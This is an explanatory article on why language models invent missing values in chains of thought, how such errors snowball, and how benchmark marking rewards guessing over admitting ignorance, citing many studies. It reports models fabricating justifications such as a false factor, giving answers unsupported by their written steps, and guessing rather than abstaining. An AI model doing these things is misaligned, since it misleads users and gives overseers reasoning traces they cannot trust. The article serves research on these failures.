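Earlier research got a different result with altered numbers. According to *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a 2023 study by Gao changed a number in an intermediate step by up to 3, and some GPT models still reached the correct answer. Both results can be true, because the models were different and a number in the middle of a chain doesn't look like an answer. In Liu's own tests, models with 7 to 8 billion weights were also more selective and rejected an added wrong number at least 70% of the time.

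Liu makes no claim about what happens while a model writes its steps, so the result is compatible with Kudo's. The tasks also differed, since Kudo's models still had a sum to do when they reached the answer, whereas Liu's text usually already contained it. Copying the answer is reasonable when the chain is sound, but it means that correct steps above an answer do not guarantee that the answer came from them. Training may not fix this easily. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, penalised unfaithful reasoning and found that answers were often still independent of the chain's content.

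### When the procedure is long

Kudo's problems took at most three steps. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, with every step spelled out. A short one runs like this, starting from x = 6 and y = 3:

- S₃ = x + y = 9
- S₄ = S₃ − y = 6
- S₅ = S₄ ÷ y = 2
- S₆ = S₅ × S₃ = 18
- S₇ = S₆ − S₄ = 12

The answer is 12. A model that stops one step early and reports 18 has done four correct calculations and skipped the fifth.

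On average, the first answer was right 63% of the time for procedures with 5 steps and 20% of the time for those with 95. Accuracy also fell by about 24 percentage points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back, instead of only the latest result. Even large recent models did much worse on long procedures. The accuracy of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with 1.1 trillion weights, and OpenAI's open 120-billion-weight model each fell by more than 55 percentage points between the shortest procedures and the longest.

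If every step had the same chance of going wrong, the drop would be far steeper. An accuracy of 63% over five steps implies about 91% per step, and at that rate fewer than 2 in 10,000 procedures of 95 steps would come out right. These accuracies are averages over very different models. Mistral 7B and Olmo 3 7B did badly at every length, so they lower the average for short procedures, but their own scores can't fall much further on long ones.

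The steps are also not always as easy as Panda and colleagues suggest. Some procedures consist only of multiplications, and 95 multiplications with starting values of 10 or more produce a number with over 90 digits. Some of the decline must therefore come from arithmetic errors. The researchers argue that arithmetic can't explain all of it, because many replies failed in other ways. Some contained no usable answer, and others gave an answer too early. Some also showed fewer steps than the procedure required, which the researchers call "under-execution". This category corresponds to skipped steps, although a premature answer can leave out steps too. Models seldom recovered from a wrong answer. Counting any correct answer in a reply, instead of only the first answer, raised the average score by about 0.03 percentage points.

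The researchers detect under-execution by counting labels such as "Step 12" in the reply. A model that combines two easy steps under one label would appear to have skipped one, and a reply with all 95 labels would pass even if the model had guessed half the values.

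## How an invented value affects the steps after it

Suppose a chatbot has to work out how many kilometres James runs in ten weeks, and the problem still doesn't mention how often he trains. Its chain of thought might have five steps:

1. Each session is 3 × 60 = 180 metres.
2. He trains 3 times a week.
3. That makes 180 × 3 = 540 metres a week.
4. Over ten weeks, he runs 540 × 10 = 5,400 metres.
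5. That is 5.4 kilometres.

The model invented the number in step 2. If James really trains twice a week, he runs 3.6 kilometres, and every result from step 3 onwards is 50% too high.

When the model writes step 3, it predicts from text that includes both the user's 60 and the 3 it wrote itself. Nothing in "He trains 3 times a week" marks the 3 as a guess, and the user could easily have written the same sentence. Chat software does mark where the user's message ends, so a model could in principle rely less on its own numbers.

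### What one guess does to the odds

If each of the five steps has a 95% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If one of them is a guess that is right 20% of the time, the chance falls to

0.95⁴ × 0.20 ≈ 0.16

or about one in six. More careful arithmetic would hardly help, because even with four perfect steps the chance would only be 20%.

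Real steps aren't independent. Suppose 100 chains have five steps each, and 25 of the steps are wrong, so 95% are right. If each wrong step is in a different chain, 75 chains have no errors, but if the wrong steps are all in the same five chains, 95 have none. Errors cluster like this when one mistake leads to others, so the formula can underestimate how many chains are flawless. It also ignores mistakes that the model corrects before it answers.

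The formula can also be too optimistic. If the 95% was measured by asking the model each step as a separate question, the model may get the same steps wrong more often in the middle of a long chain.

### How snowballing works

The idea that one false statement leads a model to make others got its name from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 500 questions of each of these types:

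- Is this number prime? (The answer was always yes.)
- Was there ever a US senator who represented this state and went to this college? (Always no.)
- Given a list of 12 one-way flights, is there a route from this city to that one? (Always no.)

GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT got 60% wrong. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, and when that answer was wrong, they then generated a justification for it. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new chat whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, the model correctly answered no. In this way, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 identified 87%. The peer-reviewed version by Zhang and colleagues (2024) added Llama 2 70B, which identified 94%.

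Testing a prime or tracing a route takes many steps in sequence, but a language model can do only a limited amount of sequential work before each token, so its opening "No" is partly a guess. The theory behind this rests on widely believed but unproven conjectures about computation. After "No, 9,677 is not prime", a coherent explanation needs a factor, so the model makes one up. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training makes this worse, because people usually remove their mistakes before they publish, and models therefore see few texts in which the writer makes an error and then takes it back.

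The prime number questions are weaker evidence for this than the flight questions. A model that tended to answer "no" would call a prime number composite and then correctly deny that 13 divides it, without recognising its earlier error. That tendency can't explain the flight results, because the models wrongly answered "yes" and then, in at least 94% of cases, rejected the flight they had made up.

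Much of the problem went away when the models reasoned before answering. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut ChatGPT's error rate from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%, though Llama 2 didn't improve. When the researchers put three problems into one question, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got more than half of the questions wrong even with the instruction, often because they again committed to an answer too early.

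Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, so a hasty "No" at the start is less of a danger than it was in 2023. But a mistake within the chain can still lead to others. In one step-by-step reply, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then chose the nonexistent flight as the only possible way to the destination.

### Known facts that come out wrong

In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues at Zhejiang University looked for similar errors in the middle of chains. They gave 2,500 maths problems to two small Qwen3 models, one of them a reasoning model. A much larger Qwen model checked the answers and, in each failed chain, picked out the first sentence that made the reasoning go wrong.

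Some of these sentences contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Others were false in themselves, such as a claim that a² + b² = 11 when a + b = 5 and ab = 6 (the correct value is 5² − 2 × 6 = 13). The larger model turned each false claim into a separate question, in this case "find a² + b²", and the researchers gave that question to the small model without the rest of the chain.

The table gives results for the ordinary chat version of Qwen3, judged by the large Qwen model and an open model from OpenAI.

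| Outcome | Qwen3 235B as judge | GPT-OSS 120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Sentence contradicts the problem or an earlier step | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| False claim, also wrong when asked separately | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| False claim, but right when asked separately | 22.8% | 21.0% |

The errors in the last row make up 68% of all failures according to the first judge, which fits the paper's "nearly 70%", and 59% according to the second. So in most failed chains, the small model could answer the question it had just got wrong. The researchers think this happens because the surrounding reasoning interferes with the model's knowledge.

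Chance could be a simpler explanation for some of these cases. If a model gets a particular sum right 80% of the time, it will sometimes fail in a chain and then probably succeed on a second try, whatever the context. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have to let the model repeat the step with the chain still in place, which their procedure doesn't include. The separate question may also be easier because the model has only one thing to do.

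Another of their tests is better evidence that context matters. They added details to existing problems that were true but irrelevant, meant to mislead the model without changing the answer. On GSM8K, the chat model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% and the reasoning model's from 94.8% to 81.5%. Accuracy fell less on harder problems, by 6 to 8 percentage points. The distracting text was in the question rather than in the model's own reasoning, so the test doesn't show how much an earlier step can interfere with a later one.

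The "known facts" in the study are also mathematical, mostly sums and rules of algebra, so they are weak evidence about whether a model that knows a book's title would get it wrong in a long answer about the series. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) is closer to that case because it tested short factual questions that models answer immediately. It counted an error as a "commitment failure" if the model had given the correct answer at least a 20% probability but still answered wrongly. In about 80% of these failures, the first token fit the correct answer and the error came later. *Daindreth's Outrider*, which is close to the correct title, *Daindreth's Outlaw*, could be an error of this kind.

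### False steps and chains that have gone wrong

In the calculation for James, only step 2 contains an unsupported claim. Steps 3 to 5 are correct calculations in a chain that has already gone wrong. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) captures this difference by giving each sentence a step-level label for whether the sentence itself introduces something false or unsupported, and a prefix-level label for whether the reasoning up to that point, taken as a whole, has gone wrong.

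Claude 4.5 labelled more than 200,000 sentences, and people checked a sample. The researchers then trained probes to predict both labels from the internal activity of the model that wrote the chain. The last column of the table is for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | R1-Distill 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that are false or unsupported | 38.8% | 36.0% | 13.7% |
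| Sentences by which the whole chain has gone wrong | 59.0% | 50.7% | 27.6% |
| Chains with a wrong final answer | 73.5% | 66.6% | 48.3% |
| Probe's accuracy on single sentences | 80.4% | 78.7% | 92.7% |
| Probe's accuracy on complete chains | 78.0% | 76.1% | 87.5% |

The gap between the first two rows shows how often sound sentences depend on bad ones. When the R1 model's reasoning chains had gone wrong, at least half of the sentences in them were not false in themselves. Someone who checked only whether each sentence was true would accept all of these.

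The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Only about 14% of the R1 model's sentences were false, so a detector that never flagged a sentence would be right about 86% of the time. Labeling every Llama chain wrong would be about 73% accurate, not far below the probe's 78.0%. The most useful result is for the R1 model's complete chains, where the probe was right 87.5% of the time and giving the same answer every time would be right only about half the time.

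The probes were also weakest early in the chain, where detecting a false value would be most useful. They caught only about a third of the false sentences in the first third of Llama's chains, compared with more than 80% in the last third, by which point a false value may already have affected many steps.

Lu and colleagues observe that the probe's estimate for the whole chain rises quickly after a false step but falls only after several corrections. This would fit the idea that an early error is hard to undo. But the evidence is a handful of example chains, and the probe's training may have produced part of the effect, because it penalised the chain estimate for being lower than the estimate for the current sentence but not for being higher.

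### When models recover

A false value in a chain of thought doesn't always ruin the answer. To test how well models recover, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered chains that had led to correct answers. They used nine open reasoning models on 600 competition maths problems, plus smaller sets in science and logic. They cut each chain at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and changed the last remaining step. In one version, they replaced it with a fabricated mathematical fact. Each model then continued its own altered chain eight times, and the researchers counted it as recovered if at least five answers were correct.

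Most of the models recovered almost every time. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, was the main exception. In one test, which changed the chain 30% of the way through, that model recovered on 65.3% of problems, compared with 94.0% for a model with 8 billion weights and 99.3% for QwQ-32B. When QwQ-32B took over the smallest model's altered chains, it recovered on 97.1%. Recovery therefore depended much more on the model that continued the chain than on the one that started it. Changes made early in a chain generally did more harm than later ones.

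One problem shows how the models did it. Putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. If the number is N, then

500 + N = 9N − 12

and N = 64. The researchers inserted a false rule, that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model replied "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and returned to the equation in the question.

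It could do this because the false rule contradicts the question, whereas an invented number of training sessions doesn't contradict anything in the problem about James. Even if the model doubts the 3, it has no correct number to go back to, so it can recover only by declining to answer or giving a conditional answer. Von Recum and colleagues also used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so the models had everything they needed to answer correctly. Their results are good evidence that models can reject false statements, but they don't show that models can recover after inventing a value to fill a gap.

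Older work on error recovery supports this distinction. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, changed numbers in GPT-4's solutions to school maths problems by up to 3. On GSM8K, the model still reached the right answer 95% of the time when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, and 79% of the time when the altered number was the result of a new calculation. When the altered result appeared twice, as in 100 + 25 = 123 followed by a sum that uses 123, the rate fell to 26%. It fell similarly on the other three sets of problems, to between 33% and 54%.

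GPT-4 and two other models of the time also recovered more often from large errors than from small ones. On GSM8K, Llama 3 70B recovered from 32% of errors when the number was too high by 1, and from 79% when it was too high by 101. This suggests that models are less likely to recover from invented values, which are usually plausible. A model might reject a claim that James trains 300 times a week but accept that he trains 3 times. In many recoveries, the model gave the correct answer without mentioning the mistake, so the written steps didn't support the answer.

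Recovering from an invented fact takes extra text, which makes answers slower and more expensive. In von Recum's study, chains became 11% to 22% longer after a fabricated fact for seven of the nine models and 66% longer for the smallest. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote almost five times as much as before, but it did much the same after a correct step written by another model, so the false fact can't be the main reason. An irrelevant paragraph from Wikipedia usually lengthened the chains more than a false fact did, and it more than doubled their length for six models.

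The models often expressed doubt just after a change, with words such as "wait", and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far without changing its meaning, expressions of doubt became rarer and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Doubt may help models recover, but paraphrasing also changes other aspects of the style. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after a fabricated fact raised the recovery rate by at most about one percentage point, partly because there was little room for improvement. Doubt alone isn't enough, as DeepSeek-R1's replies to the incomplete school problems showed.

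### When the value is passed on

An invented value can also spread beyond the chain of thought if another program or person uses the answer. At first the value may be easy to trace, because 540 ÷ 180 gives back the assumed 3. But if a second model rewrites "540 metres a week" as "James runs more than most beginners", the reader can no longer recover the 3 by division.

*The Hallucination Snowball* measured this effect in a financial analysis system that passed its work through four AI agents. The researchers planted 346 false claims at the first stage. Later stages used the false figures in new calculations, then in prose, and then in approved conclusions. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the false claims at the first stage but only 50.9% at the last, and 23.7% reached the final output completely undetected.

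## Why training favours a guess over an admission of ignorance

An invented value can't spread if the model writes "the problem doesn't mention how often James trains" and stops there. Models sometimes do this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 preprint by a group led by Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI, explains why they so often give a number instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version with new experiments in *Nature* in April 2026, under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

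The argument has two parts, one for each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and this produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant and could teach it to admit ignorance, but the tests they use to compare models reward guessing.

### Errors from error-free text

Kalai and colleagues start by comparing writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is in a sense harder, because a model that wrote only valid statements would have to tell them apart from invalid ones.

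To make this exact, they define a yes/no test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test consists of true statements from the same source as the training text, and half consists of plausible false statements picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training, because it already gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| false statements, the model's verdict is "valid" when its probability for a statement is above 1/|E|, and "invalid" otherwise. The theorem then links the two kinds of error:

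err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, err_IIV is its error rate on the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration by comparing how often the model writes the statements above the cut-off, as a group, with how often they occur in real text.

The novelist's birthday shows how the terms work. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model that has never seen the date might give each of the 365 a probability of 1/365, which is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so its verdict on every date is "invalid". That is correct for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half, which makes err_IIV one half. Nothing is above the cut-off, so δ is zero, and

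err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 ≈ 0.9973

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 0.9973.

The model could avoid all these errors by always writing "I don't know", which is a valid reply under the theorem, but then δ would be large. Suppose that 95% of the replies to such questions in the training text give a date and 5% admit ignorance. For a model that never gives a date, δ is 0.95, the right-hand side is negative, and the theorem no longer rules out an error rate of zero.

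Pretraining pushes the model away from this solution. The penalty at each point is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. A model that copies the 95:5 split and spreads its 95% evenly over the dates has an average penalty of about 5.8, compared with about 8.5 for a model that reverses the split and puts 95% on "I don't know". Pretraining therefore teaches a model to admit ignorance about as often as such admissions appear in the text, however often it lacks the answer. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions found that the pretrained model was well calibrated, as we would expect from this training.

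### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many of the birthdays people ask about will be missing from the training data. They borrow a method from Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the entries in a large collection of birthdays are for people who appear only once, about a fifth of any further entries will probably be for people who aren't in the collection.

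This gives a minimum error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors needn't involve the people whose birthdays appeared once, because the number of those people is only used to estimate how many birthdays never appeared.

The word "about" allows for corrections that matter when there is little data. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum is roughly 18% with 100 million training examples and 8% with a million. With 10,000, there is no guaranteed minimum. Capital cities appear so often that the minimum for them is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues also cite a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirms the relationship.

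This explanation fits book titles less well. Authors, shops and libraries all repeat them, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet invented references are a well-known problem. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this. Their theorem sets only a minimum error rate, and they suggest that neural networks may be worse than databases at storing titles. That could also apply to the Daindreth series, since its titles are on several websites.

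Counting letters is a clearer example of a model poorly suited to its task. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Models receive such a word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelt the word out in its chain of thought and correctly found one D. A longer chain of thought can fill a gap like this, but it can't produce a birthday that was never in the training data.

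Hallucination is not inevitable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could move a language model in that direction. But when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

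### Why any guess beats a blank

Most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. A model asked for a birthday it doesn't know will therefore score better on average by naming a random date, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, than by answering "I don't know".

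The preprint examined ten popular tests, including SWE-bench, which has models repair software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Nine of the ten give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users on a 10-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations, so "I don't know" would probably get the lower score. Several of the tests also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

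Examiners have long had a remedy for this, which is to deduct points for wrong answers. To discourage a model from answering unless it is more than t sure, the examiner deducts t/(1 − t) points for each error. The average score for a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The table shows what this means for a guess that has a 30% chance of being right.

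| Threshold t | Points deducted for an error | Average score for the guess | Score for a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | 0 |

In the third row, for example, 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The preprint gives the deduction at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version uses 3.)

A small deduction for wrong answers may not be enough to discourage guessing. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who sets zoology exams takes off 0.3 points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so it still gains a little on average.

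Marking by accuracy can also make a more reliable system look worse. Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In one version, the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its errors fell from about 44% of the questions to about 14%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would place the abstaining version lower.

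This shows that the usual scores reward guessing. It is harder to show that the scores made models guess. OpenAI's plain-language summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Scores affect a model only when its developers use them to choose training data, methods or which version to release. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do this, which is plausible, but their experiments tested finished models and didn't compare otherwise identical models trained under different marking schemes.

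### How often models answer when they don't know

Accuracy measures how many questions a model gets right, but not how many of the rest it answers wrongly or leaves unanswered. The *Nature* paper's SimpleQA results let us calculate both of those numbers for six models when the questions mention no scoring system.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of all questions it didn't get right |
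|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |

(For the first four models, the last three columns are calculated from rounded scores, so the final column could be off by a few percentage points.)

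o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. If each error lost one point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −56.2.

The researchers then repeated the test, telling the models that only correct answers would count, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now left just 1.5% of the questions unanswered, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. GPT-5-mini had answered about another 62% of the questions but gained only 5.8 percentage points in accuracy. Fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been well judged.

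Low accuracy can therefore reflect caution as well as ignorance. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed GPT-5 by 12 percentage points on the plain questions, but by only 4 when both were told to guess.

Another test, AA-Omniscience, comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy on it in spring 2026, the highest result until then, and had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. Since these figures add up to more than 100%, the hallucination rate must be a share of the questions that the model didn't get right, like the last column of the table. Out of 100 questions, that would be 57 right answers, roughly 38 wrong ones and about 5 abstentions.

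On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever abstained, but it also had the highest score of the four large models when a point was deducted for each error. It guessed more than the others and also had more knowledge. These results don't support, as a general rule, the conclusion in Live in the Future that the top-scoring models are the ones that guess most readily rather than the most knowledgeable ones.

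Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model could answer every question wrongly and still be perfectly calibrated if it stated 0% confidence each time. A reader who ignored the stated confidence would be left with only false answers.

The large models also did badly when the researchers told them how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. They abstained more often as the deduction rose, but when it was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than leaving every question blank. The tests date from February 2026, and developers have released newer models since, so the table may not show how the best chatbots perform now. It is better evidence that a model can be accurate and still guess often.

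### Rewarding only the final answer

SimpleQA asks for single facts. In a chain of thought, the gap comes partway through, and the score usually depends on the final number.

Suppose a reasoning model in training makes ten attempts at the problem about James with the number of sessions missing. Eight attempts end with "the problem doesn't give enough information". One assumes two sessions a week and answers 360 metres, and one assumes three and answers 540. If the answer key still has 540, only the attempt that assumed three sessions is rewarded. Training then makes everything in that attempt more likely, including the unchecked sentence "He trains 3 times a week".

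Developers mostly train models on problems that have an answer, so missing premises should be rare. But a model will also reach gaps in solvable problems, for instance when it can't recall a formula or compute a cosine. Continuing with a plausible value will sometimes earn the reward, while stopping never will. The same reasoning applied to the birthday calculation, except that here a chain of steps separates the guess from the graded answer.

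Deducting points for a wrong final answer would make guessing less rewarding. The five-step chain in the previous section had a 77% chance of being right without a guess and 16% with one. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 3, the chain without a guess would score about 0.1 on average and the chain with one about −2.3. Stopping at the gap would score 0, which is better than guessing.

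Researchers disagree about whether training for reasoning makes models invent more. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) named the suspected side effect the "hallucination tax". The survey by Hu and colleagues reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but the studies it reviews conflict. One found that reinforcement learning alone tends to increase hallucination, but that supervised training on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning can reduce it. Another found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after supervised training. A third found that letting models reason for longer doesn't reliably make them more factual.

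Comparisons of finished models, such as the one by Fan's group, can't settle this, but they show that reasoning models differ in how often they leave questions unanswered. Of two such models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, one left 1% of SimpleQA questions unanswered and the other 33%.

### What happened when the reward checked the steps

A chemistry experiment comes closer to a direct test because it follows one line of models through successive stages of training. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied Chem-R, a model trained to solve problems about molecules. Its chains of thought often mention functional groups, which are small clusters of atoms such as a carboxylic acid. Software can check whether a molecule contains a given group, so the researchers could test each claim. They counted a claim as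 fabricated if the group did not appear in the molecule in the question, the model's answer or the reference answer (if there was one).

| Stage of training | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| General model, before any chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After supervised training on chemical reasoning | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer | 22.6% |
| After reinforcement learning that also checked the claims | 4.3% |

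In the final stage, training rewarded a correct answer only if the chain contained no fabricated group. The model's task performance didn't drop, and its chains stayed about as long, so it didn't achieve the 4.3% just by writing less.

Rewarding the answer alone made almost no difference to the fabrications, and the researchers' other results suggest why. They gave Chem-R 3,300 descriptions of molecules and asked for the structures. It got 41% exactly right, and nearly a third of those correct answers followed a chain of reasoning with at least one fabricated claim. In one case, the chain mentioned nitrogen atoms in a molecule that had none, yet the final answer was correct. Chains leading to right and wrong answers had nearly the same level of fabrication, so a reward based on the answer did not discourage it.

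These results support part of the argument about incentives. Training barely changed the rate of false statements when they did not affect the reward, and removed most of them when they were penalised. But the results don't show that rewarding only answers made fabrication worse, since a rise from 22.1% to 22.6% is negligible. They also come from only one line of models in one field.

The fabricated groups had little influence on the answer. When Li and colleagues replaced a correct group in the chain with a wrong one, between 1% and 11% of the correct answers became wrong, depending on the model and task. The same change in the question made between 16% and 78% wrong. James's three sessions, by contrast, determine the final number. An answer-only reward has some effect on a value like that, because most wrong guesses lead to a wrong answer and earn nothing, but a lucky guess still earns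 as much as a calculation.

### No model of the world

DeLong explained the Daindreth list by saying that chatbots have no world model, meaning no internal picture of the things their words describe. The strongest form of this explanation predicts that a gap makes no difference to the model. It should write that James trains 3 times a week as readily as that 3 × 3 is 9, and nothing in its text or internal activity should distinguish the two.

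There is a good deal of evidence that models can at least partly detect when they don't know something. Nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's chains of reasoning mentioned that a number was missing. Several models have internal features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. GPT-5-mini left blank most of the questions it couldn't answer, and did much worse on them when it had to guess. It couldn't have chosen so well which questions to skip without some information about what it knew.

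The theorem about errors in the preprint by Kalai's group applies to any system fitted to the distribution of a body of text, whether or not it works by predicting the next word. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten argues that a language model can't meaningfully be said to know an answer, because it can only produce the next most probable token. Kalai's group anticipates this objection in the preprint, noting that people also speak one word at a time and that this reveals little about what they know.

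A weaker version of DeLong's explanation, that the model's picture of the world is patchy, is harder to dismiss. A patchy picture would contain errors such as a series with all its books present but in the wrong order. Incentives can explain why the chatbot gave DeLong a list of titles instead of declining, but not why it put *Daindreth's Assassin* second.

### Shameless guesses

Scott Alexander's account is close to the second half of Kalai's. As the networking blog ipSpace summarises it in *Worth Reading* (2026), training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalise incorrect ones, so models make "shameless guesses". The blog adds that a model that admits ignorance is bad for business.

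If this is right, a model should have some indication that it is guessing, and it should guess less when wrong answers are penalised more heavily. The SimpleQA results partly support both predictions. But the four large models did not weigh the odds correctly, because they kept answering at penalties where declining to answer would have scored higher. The chemistry study found something similar. It measured uncertainty by how much a model's answers varied between attempts, and this measure hardly differed between models that hallucinated at very different rates, though the evidence is weak because the study covered only five models.

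Some of Alexander's readers object that training does penalise wrong answers. This is true in pretraining, and one reader explains why pretraining differs from a school exam. The model spreads its probability over all possible tokens instead of committing to one, and the penalty depends on how little it gave to the correct token, so it isn't clear what a penalty for guessing would mean. The exam comparison works much better for post-training, where the model produces a whole answer and gets a mark for it.

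Another comment, apparently by Alexander, mentions an explanation he cut from an earlier draft, which compared chatbots to people with Wernicke's, a brain disorder that can cause confabulation. He cut it because he had no good idea how training would reward such errors. Some inventions do look more like confabulation than like an exam guess. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 couldn't have earned it any marks for the sum.

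### Text that rarely admits ignorance

People rarely write that they don't know a novelist's birthday, and textbook problems almost always include the numbers needed to solve them. A model that imitates such text will put a date or number where one usually appears. We should therefore expect models to admit ignorance mainly in settings where writers did so in the training text.

Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved like this with Michael Batkin's sport. It guessed the sport in plain text but not in the chat format, where training had included refusals. The chemistry results fit too, since supervised training, in which a model imitates worked examples, reduced fabrications from 34.7% to 22.1%.

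Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training data would not be enough to stop a model from inventing facts. Kalai and colleagues designed their theorem to allow for many such examples, and it still gives a minimum error rate. In the birthday data, 20% of the facts appear once. If developers double the data by adding an equal number of replies that admit ignorance, the share of one-off facts falls to 10%, and so does the minimum error rate. But a calibrated model now gives a date only half the time, so about 20% of the dates it gives are still wrong.

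To improve on that, the model would have to learn which birthdays it doesn't know. Other people's writing can't teach it this, because someone who writes "I don't know" is reporting a gap in their own knowledge. The model would need examples that match what it does and doesn't know.

Imitation also doesn't easily explain why similar models differ so much. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini were presumably trained on similar text, yet o4-mini left 2.6% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered and GPT-5-mini left 63.2%. Choices made in post-training are a more likely explanation.

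### Where the theory doesn't reach

The arguments about birthdays apply less directly to the problem about James. Kalai's group excludes latent context, its term for facts that are in neither the question nor the reply. In its example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model replies about mobile phones. Whether that reply is an error depends on what the user had in mind, and so does whether a guess at how often James trains is an error.

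Another weakness of the marking scheme is that it sorts replies only into right, wrong and no answer, which leaves no place for a conditional reply such as "if he trains three times a week, 540 metres". Kalai and colleagues call this division deliberately simple and would like tests to handle expressions such as "I would guess". They also point out that users rarely state how confident they want an answer to be. A model that abstains sensibly when an exam question states the penalty for a wrong answer would still have to estimate how much harm a wrong distance would do to the user.

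## What reduces invented values, and at what cost

Anyone can add a sentence to a prompt asking a chatbot to check for missing information before it answers. Developers can also train the model to stop at a gap, or connect it to a search engine or a tool that runs code. Each remedy works for only some gaps, and some make the model refuse questions it could have answered.

### Adding a warning to the question

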